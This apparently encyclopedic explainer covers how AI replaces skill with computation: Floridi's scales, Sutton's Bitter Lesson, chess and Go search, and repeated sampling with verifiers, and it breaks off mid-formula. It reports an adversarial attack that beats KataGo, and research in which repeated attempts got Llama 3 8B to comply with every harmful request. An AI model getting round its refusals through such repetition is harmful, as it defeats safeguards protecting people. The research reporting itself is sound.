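# Turning Difficult Tasks into Computationally Complex Ones: How the Strategy Works in AI and Where It Fails

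## What does it mean to turn a difficult task into a complex one?

Turning a difficult task into a complex one is a strategy in artificial intelligence (AI) that replaces skill with computation. Where a skilled person relies on dexterity or judgement, a machine reaches the same result through a very large number of simple steps. In chess, the usual example, a strong human player considers a few promising moves, while a conventional program examines many millions of positions.

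The philosopher Luciano Floridi described the strategy in these terms in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019) and predicted that successful AI would follow it. Six days earlier, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton had concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods that can use ever more computation end up ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. The two arguments overlap but are about different things, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

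### Floridi's two scales

According to Floridi, AI separates success at a task from any need for intelligence in performing it. The chess app on his phone plays better than he does and needs no intelligence to do so. Wherever designers can make this separation, some AI solution is possible in principle, so the future of the field depends on which problems allow it, both technically and at a tolerable price. To identify those problems, he sorts problems by two resources needed to solve them, computation and skill.

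Complexity here means how many computing steps and how much memory a task requires. Computer scientists' standard way to measure it is with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed instructions. The number of steps measures the time a problem takes, and the length of tape used measures the memory. Floridi combines both into a single scale from 0 (simple) to 1 (complex).

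Difficulty is how much skill a task requires, and it has no comparable measure. Floridi draws on research into human motor development, which distinguishes gross motor skills, such as walking or kicking a ball, from fine ones, such as writing or playing an instrument. Because that research mostly assesses the people performing a task rather than the task itself, he stipulates a second scale for tasks, from 0 (easy) to 1 (difficult). He places his examples towards one end or the other of each scale without assigning them numbers.

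| Task | Difficulty | Complexity | Floridi's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a light | Low | Low | Very few steps, and a child can do it |
| Tying shoes | High | Low | A short procedure that takes advanced motor skill |
| Washing dishes | Low | High | Many steps, more with every dish, but little skill |
| Ironing shirts | High | High | Heavy demands on both resources |
| Football | High | Low | Simple, yet a World Cup-winning team of androids is science fiction |
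| Chess | Low | High | Anyone can learn the rules in minutes, but the game is very complex |

Floridi puts chess at the easy end because its rules are easy to learn. This looks odd, since learning the rules is not the same as playing well. It also suggests that a task's difficulty may depend on how one describes it, which is an objection to the scales.

Floridi's diagram has a dotted arrow from the corner for simple but difficult tasks, such as tying shoes, to the corner for complex but easy ones, such as washing dishes. He expects successful AI to move along this arrow. He writes that "Difficulty is the enemy of machines, complexity is their friend", so the number of steps can grow enormously as long as the task requires less skill. His method is enveloping, which means redesigning an environment until a machine with limited skills can succeed in it. A dishwasher, for example, works inside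 a watertight box but would fail at a kitchen sink.

Floridi predicts that developers will translate difficult problems into complex ones as far as they feasibly can, and he accepts that this may not happen for some tasks because of ingenuity, cost or what customers want. His forecast depends largely on that condition. A claim that people will make an exchange wherever they can is almost impossible to refute unless somebody can say beforehand where that is. Floridi describes a general trend and gives some persuasive household examples, but he offers no test for separating the feasible tasks from the others.

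*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which models the economics of automation, also starts from the observation that the computation a task takes a machine often differs starkly from how hard people find it. In that model, however, complexity is what holds automation back. At any moment, machines can take over tasks only up to a certain level of complexity, and people keep the rest. This is compatible with Floridi's view if one reads turning difficulty into complexity as replacing one kind of obstacle with another. A task that needs a trillion steps can be automated once somebody can afford the computation, whereas no amount of spending on computation is enough for a task that needs a skill nobody knows how to build.

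### The same exchange in cognitive tasks

Floridi drew his map for AI in physical environments, and most of his examples are physical tasks, but he has since made the point more generally. Floridi (2020), in a later abstract also titled *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, lists the translation of difficult problems into complex ones among five developments in AI as a whole, and his book *The ethics of artificial intelligence* has a section on it. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, comes close to applying it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. He writes that, with enough data and calculation, such models do "statistically" what people do "semantically", which means they work on the form of a text rather than its meaning.

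A dishwasher cleans dishes inside a watertight box, but designers cannot build such a box around tasks like proving a theorem or repairing a program. Much of the skill in these tasks is knowing which of many possibilities to try. If designers cannot supply that knowledge, they can have the machine try a large number of possibilities and keep one that works.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), a paper on how to measure tasks for people and machines alike, gives this thought an exact form. It takes a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find the best policy. The count includes the steps spent on trying out wrong policies and on verifying them:

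difficulty = log (steps to find and verify the best policy)

A padlock with a six-digit code illustrates the formula. Anyone who knows the code can open the lock by turning six wheels. Finding the code by trial can take a million attempts, or about 2 to the power of 20, so with logarithms to base 2 and one step per attempt, the difficulty is about 20. Each further unit of difficulty doubles the work. The paper distinguishes this quantity from the problem's computational complexity. The quantity also differs slightly from Floridi's difficulty, which is a demand for skill and leaves open where the skill comes from. But the formula explains why computation can stand in for skill. According to the paper, the search can be intellectual, evolutionary or cultural, a distinction it takes from Alan Turing. On that view, a skilled person has the result of a search that somebody, or natural selection,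 has already carried out, and a computer without the skill can carry out its own search.

One way to do this is search, which in programming means systematically generating possible moves or solutions and comparing where they lead. A chess program, for example, lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. Because it can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, it also needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores how promising an unfinished position is, for instance by counting the pieces each side has left. Programmers may write this rule by hand, or the program may learn it.

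In repeated sampling, a language model makes many independent attempts at the same problem, such as writing a hundred different fixes for one software bug. Researchers measure success by coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes five attempts at each of ten problems and solves seven of them at least once, its pass@5 is 70%.

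Simulation means computing how a system would behave from rules or a model of it, instead of observing the system. Floridi's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. That is about seven times as many games as in a standard reference collection drawn from the whole history of chess. AlphaZero could do this because chess has constitutive rules, which generate every legal move, whereas the rules of football only limit an activity that people already engage in.

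### Sutton's lesson

AlphaZero is also the kind of program Sutton has in mind. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers mostly work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

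Sutton sees the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at once and is personally satisfying. Later the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning, the two methods that in his view can use unlimited computation. (A program learns when it adjusts itself in response to data or experience.) The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

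Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that infers the most likely sequence of words from a recording and takes much more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate language processing. Computer vision researchers likewise replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that contain only a few general assumptions about images.

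Sutton argues from historical cases that he selected himself, and he does not present his conclusion as a law. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that general methods had "totally won" the old dispute within AI, but he also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy. Readers have often taken the essay to claim more. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading fits the text better, because Sutton asks for general methods that keep improving as computation grows, and people still have to invent those methods.

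### Two claims that can come apart

Floridi says machines will take over the tasks that designers can change to require less skill, however many computing steps that adds. Sutton says which research methods will succeed as computation gets cheaper. In Sutton's cases, the task doesn't change. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to play by the ordinary rules of chess, and speech recognisers have to cope with people talking as they always have.

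A dishwasher is therefore good evidence for Floridi but not for Sutton, because engineers designed it for a single job and the basic machine neither searches nor learns. Speech recognition is good evidence for Sutton. It also turned a difficult task into a complex one, since computation took over work that had required a trained listener. But it doesn't support the route Floridi expected, because nobody had to redesign the environment to suit the machine.

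The two men also differ over where human ingenuity should go. Floridi concludes that the future of AI depends on people's ability to design, above all to redesign the settings in which machines operate. Sutton wants researchers to stop putting their own discoveries into machines and to build only the methods by which machines can discover things. Their advice conflicts less than it seems to, because a machine that searches for itself still needs a goal and a way to tell whether it has reached it, and people usually have to provide both. People may end up applying some of the skill that Sutton would keep out of the program to its surroundings, by designing the rules of the game or the tests that a solution has to pass.

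### Candidates, judges and costs

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished attempt. For example, a set of software tests runs a repaired program and checks whether it now behaves as it should. An evaluation function, by contrast, scores work still in progress. A verifier can make mistakes, including false positives, which are wrong attempts that it accepts. A program might pass every test and then fail on an input the tests left out. The more attempts a machine makes, the more chances it has to produce a false positive.

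Some tasks are much easier to verify than others. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the population would take years. Wei adds that people can make verification easier by preparing in advance. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written good tests, checking each new program is quick. Writing those tests takes skill, and should be counted as part of the work of turning a difficult task into a complex one.

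The strategy uses computation at two stages, training and inference. Developers use training computation once, to build a model, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero played chess against itself for nine hours. Inference computation is required each time someone uses the finished model on a problem, for example when a language model writes pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in general-purpose AI came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training afterwards and extra computation at the time of use.

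In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how that extra computation affects performance. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they tested up to twelve models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven sets of hard tasks. They measured computation in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number. Larger budgets improved performance substantially in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics, command-line work and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines. The gains were weaker on the other sets. On five of the seven sets, they also compared letting models submit answers repeatedly, with confirmation only that each answer had been saved, with telling them whether each answer was right. Repeated submission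 helped on all five. Feedback on correctness helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of real software repairs, where a model could use it to decide whether to keep looking, but such feedback is usually unavailable for a new question.

Judging candidate answers can easily take more work than generating them. Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers to a problem. A program that checks one answer a second would finish in under three hours. An expert who needs an hour for each would take about five years of full-time work, so the computation would have saved almost no skilled labour. To evaluate a claim that computation has replaced skill, we therefore need to know what generates the candidates, what judges them, how often a wrong one is accepted, and how much computation or labour it takes to generate and judge each one.

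## How did search replace judgement in board games?

The rules of a board game determine every legal move and who has won, so a program can generate moves and score finished games without an expert's help. But it lacks a strong player's judgement of who is ahead in an unfinished position and which moves deserve attention. In chess, programmers made up for this with very fast search and an evaluation function written by hand. The same approach failed in Go, where programs reached the top only after learning their evaluation from data and from games against themselves.

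### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Conventional chess programs choose moves by minimax, a procedure that assumes both sides will play as well as they can. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies to a chosen depth and scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which gives higher scores to positions that favour the program. It then works backwards through the tree, choosing the lowest-scoring move at each of the opponent's turns and the highest-scoring move at each of its own. If the evaluation function is right, the score for each current option is that of the best outcome the program can force after that move.

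Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose a program has examined move A completely and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the program one pawn ahead. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply wins the program's knight. B is already worse than A, whatever the other replies are, so the program skips them and everything that would have followed from them. Alpha and beta are the two limits the program tracks during the search, one for the result each side can already guarantee.

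A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, therefore leads to 35⁸ positions, or about 2 trillion. If the program always happens to examine the strongest move first, pruning cuts the number to

35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 ≈ 3 million

The exponent halves because the program can reject a move after finding one good reply to it, so at every second level it can examine one option instead of 35. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about three hours and the pruned search about a sixtieth of a second.

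No program can order its moves perfectly, since that would require already knowing the best ones. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading conventional program, got close in 2016. It ordered moves by running a shallow search before a deeper one and by applying rules of thumb about captures. It searched further along forcing lines, such as checks, and less far along unpromising ones. Before scoring a position, it played out any unresolved captures, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange gives a misleading total. Many of these refinements encode knowledge of chess, so even the search contained some human judgement.

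### The combinatorial explosion

Pruning roughly doubles how far a program can look ahead in a given time, but the work still grows exponentially, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. Every two extra moves multiply the work by 35. With ideal pruning, a program must examine about 100 million positions to look ten moves ahead, 3.7 billion to look twelve ahead and 129 billion to look fourteen ahead. A machine that examines 200 million positions a second would need half a second to look ten moves ahead and nearly eleven minutes to look fourteen ahead.

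In 1973 the combinatorial explosion became an argument against much of AI research. Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned a survey of the field from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the council wanted help deciding which AI projects to fund. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Lighthill wrote that in automated theorem proving the explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers, and that programs succeeded only when their programmers put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem.

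Chess was one of Lighthill's main examples. After about twenty-five years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. Lighthill credited even this modest success to the people who had written the evaluation functions. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer added speed and reliability. According to an overview published with a later edition of the Lighthill report, the report caused a massive, almost decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the funding body.

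Lighthill was right about how fast the search tree grows, and no later chess program escaped that growth. But a program can beat a person without searching the whole tree if it searches further ahead or evaluates positions better than its opponent. Computers were about to become fast enough to search further ahead.

### How much chess did Deep Blue know?

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov twenty-five years after Lighthill wrote his survey. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes a supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips made only for chess, 480 in all. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), which adds up to about a billion. But splitting one search among hundreds of chips wastes much of their capacity, and *Deep Blue* puts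 the average during the match at 126 million positions a second.

Sutton attributes the victory to "massive, deep search" and describes the losers as researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess. Deep Blue's design does not fit this contrast well. Slides on its chip from the chip-design conference Hot Chips list the principle "Chip speed is secondary". The designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players. The finished evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their weights by hand. Deep Blue also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. After a game left the prepared openings, this database steered the machine towards moves that strong players had often chosen with success.

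Search was still indispensable. The programs Lighthill described also had evaluation functions full of human knowledge, and masters beat them easily. But between 1972 and 1997 chess programs gained knowledge as well as speed, and a six-game match cannot show how much each contributed. Deep Blue is good evidence that computation can replace a grandmaster's ability to pick out a few promising moves. It is weaker evidence for Sutton's lesson that programmers should leave human knowledge out. He acknowledges that learning played little part in 1997, and Go supports his view more strongly.

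### Learned judgement in Go

On an empty Go board a player can place a stone on any of 361 points or pass. Assuming a typical 250 choices per turn over a whole game, looking eight moves ahead leads to about 15 quintillion positions, nearly seven million times as many as in chess. Ideal pruning would reduce this to about 8 billion, which a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search in 40 seconds, so the number of moves was only part of the obstacle. Pruning depends on a sound evaluation function, and nobody could write one for Go. A chess program can learn a good deal about a position by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which may become clear only dozens of moves later.

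DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge moves and positions in ways that programmers could not write into code. One neural network, trained at first on games by strong human players, suggested promising moves. Another, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who was winning. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

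AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position and returns two things, a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. The program combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one path at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move along the path. At each step, it follows the move with the highest total of

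Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second favours moves that have a high probability but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

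Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.5, so A scores 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56. It has tried move B 9 times, with an average value of 0.4 and a network probability of 0.3, so B scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and gets the next simulation. If B's average has not improved after 10 more tries, A has the higher score. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

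The same search also trains the network. AlphaZero starts with random settings and plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations for each move. It records how often the search chose each move and, at the end, who won. Silver and colleagues then adjust the network to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

In the first term, z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the value the network predicted. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the proportions in which the search chose the moves, π. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick unaided, training the network to match the search improves it. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go,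 with a separate network for each game. Some 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Those counts make AlphaZero look somewhat more efficient than it was, since running a large neural network takes far more computation than adding up hand-written scores, and the two programs used different hardware. Still, AlphaZero started with no knowledge of chess strategy. It had the rules, a network shaped to fit the grid of the board, and a few settings based on the typical number of legal moves and length of a game.

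Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search also tolerates evaluation errors better than minimax does. Minimax passes a single position's score up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can determine the choice of move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of many positions, so their errors tend to cancel out as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that all earlier top programs in chess and shogi had relied on alpha-beta search and game-specific knowledge, and that a general learning method beat them. It adds that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The method carries over from game to game, but the training computation must be repeated for each new game.

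Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess program of its time, still uses alpha-beta search, now with a small, fast neural network to help judge positions. Learning has replaced much of the hand-written evaluation in chess, while two quite different kinds of search remain competitive.

### Exchanging training for search

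A program can become stronger by training longer or by searching more at each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so he could make the game harder in small steps. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played them against one another.

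Strength rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Among programs that played better than randomly but less than perfectly, one with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Adding one row and one column to the board, for instance going from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

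Jones then varied the amount of search in finished models on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training computation, he could cut inference computation about fifteenfold and keep the same strength, until almost no search was left. This surprised him, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at inference than in training. His explanation is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all the positions that might come up. Whether to add training or search depends on how often people use the program. If training takes as much computation as playing 1,000 games, training ten times longer reduces total computation once the program has played more than about 9,600 games.

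Connect Four and Pentago are much smaller games than chess or Go, and the exact rate may not carry over. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) calculates that, if the trend did hold for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have played better after the same amount of training with a network up to a hundred times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which is a disadvantage in timed games.

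Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to move all of the search in chess into training. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. They then trained a 270-million-parameter neural network to predict the resulting 15 billion scores. To choose a move, the network scores each legal option once and the program plays the highest, without examining the opponent's replies. The network could not have played whole games from memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data.

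The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against computers and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. In their own tournament, Stockfish with the same short time limit used to produce the training scores was about 400 points stronger than the network, which means an expected score of about 91%.

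In the same tournament, adding search raised the ratings of two programs by roughly 450 points each, with no change to their networks. AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it chose moves by its value estimates alone and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. The corresponding ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, were 2418 and 2858.

Ruoss and colleagues' network still depended on search, because search produced the scores it was trained on. Producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about 24 years. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, accordingly describes this approach as distilling a search-based program into a network. The network also had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch aimlessly between plans, so Ruoss and colleagues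 let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

By 2022 Go programs were far stronger than any human, so it was surprising that one of them kept losing to a program that human amateurs could beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned only how to beat that one player. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves. With 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 97% of its games against a version that searched enough to be clearly superhuman.

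It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate fell only when it was too late, often one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

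Extra search gave KataGo only limited protection. The adversary's win rate was 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures rest on only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Monte Carlo tree search can average out scattered errors, but averaging helps little here because the network errs in the same direction in almost every position with such a ring. More simulations then mostly repeat the same mistake, unless one of them reaches the capture.

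KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trap was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, until it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo network at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined KataGo after more of this special training, and put another copy through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to resist. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. They trained new adversaries against each defence, so the win rates below come from different attackers.

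| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on trap positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
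| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds it defeated all the earlier adversaries. It often lost to the separately trained adversary, but only rarely when it used eight times as much search. But every defended program lost to some new version of the ring attack, even though human players find the variations easy to handle. The last adversary in the series was trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program it attacked.

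Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore the strange positions that a bad but cunning player would create, so it can play tens of millions of games without learning to judge those positions. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

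## When can many attempts replace one skilled attempt?

The rules of Go determine whether a program has won, but when a language model repairs software or solves mathematics problems, the rules of the task usually don't determine whether its answer is right. Repeated sampling can still replace a single skilled attempt, but only if the model produces a right answer at least occasionally and users can distinguish it from the wrong ones. Extra computation usually makes a right answer more likely to appear among the samples, but identifying it depends on the verifier.

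### How coverage grows

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99% chance. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, reaching 99% takes about 46,000 attempts. If it is zero, no number of attempts helps. A user who has seen 1,000 failures has little basis for deciding whether to continue, because a 0.01% chance and a zero chance usually produce the same results up to that point.

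*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this growth on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Its best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. A fix counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time resolved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also resolved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software, and cost less.

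Some very weak models improved even more. Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by a larger model to easier problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but they did not check Pythia's. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, p was 0 or nearly 0 for all eight Pythia models. None of them solved a single problem with 10,000 attempts at each, probably because they had seen little code in training.

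All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones solve far more on a single attempt. The percentages are out of date, but the shape of the curves still matters when deciding how many attempts to run.

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a single problem

The formula holds for a single problem with a fixed p. It overestimates coverage when p is the average over a benchmark whose problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the MATH problems in Brown and colleagues' data 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61% (Iyengar, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026), because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

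Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that differences in success rate between problems always lower coverage in this way. In an extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts per problem will solve 99.9% of them, but they will solve only half.

Statisticians would say that the attempts are correlated: a failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where several people from one household reveal less about a country than the same number of strangers. The effective number of independent attempts is

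k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. At ρ = 0.1, ten attempts are worth about five and 1,000 are worth fewer than ten. This limit applies to how precisely the attempts measure a model's average accuracy. It does not cap coverage, which keeps rising on every problem where p is above 0. In the data Bay and Yearick examined, repeated attempts at the same problem were nearly independent, so the original formula works well as long as each problem has its own p.

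This leaves a puzzle about the shape of the curve. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Across a benchmark, however, Brown and colleagues' curves often follow a power law, in which the unsolved share eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/kᵇ for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the mix of problems. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over all of them gives an unsolved share of

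1 / (k + 1)

Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, seven attempts would leave less than 1% unsolved. The easy problems are solved early, and those that remain are less and less likely to be solved on any one attempt, so each further gain takes many more attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p raised to the power b − 1. A small b means that there are many problems that a single attempt almost never solves. They tested this on Pythia's attempts at mathematics problems and on repeated attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules. Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the allotted attempts. It had no group of requests that it almost always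 refused, and its curve rose faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the exponent b, because halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) puts b at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and at 0.12 for the DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite. Halving the unsolved share therefore takes about 8 times as many attempts on HumanEval and about 320 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues' 250 attempts cut the unsolved share from 84% to 44%. If the trend continued, halving it again would take about 80,000 attempts per issue. Someone who wants to solve many issues, and doesn't mind which, would do better to spread the attempts over new issues.

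Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on MATH would have added 5 percentage points if their failures had been unrelated, but the actual gain was 1.6. Some problems remain unsolved even with many different systems. Of the 500 software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

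### How accurate are the accepted attempts?

Coverage assumes that somebody can always pick out the right attempt. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts right attempts at a rate t and wrong attempts at a rate f. Among a large number of attempts, the share that is right and accepted is pt, and the share that is wrong and accepted is (1 − p)f. The accuracy of the accepted attempts is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

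Suppose a verifier accepts every right attempt and only 1% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 1%. If a model is right 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts will include 100 right ones, and the verifier will accept all of them along with 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted attempts will be right. If a model is right half the time, the verifier will accept 5,000 right attempts and 50 wrong ones, so about 99% of the accepted attempts will be right.

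The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts change neither figure. They only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a right answer after k attempts, if the user picks at random among the accepted ones, as the accuracy above multiplied by

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

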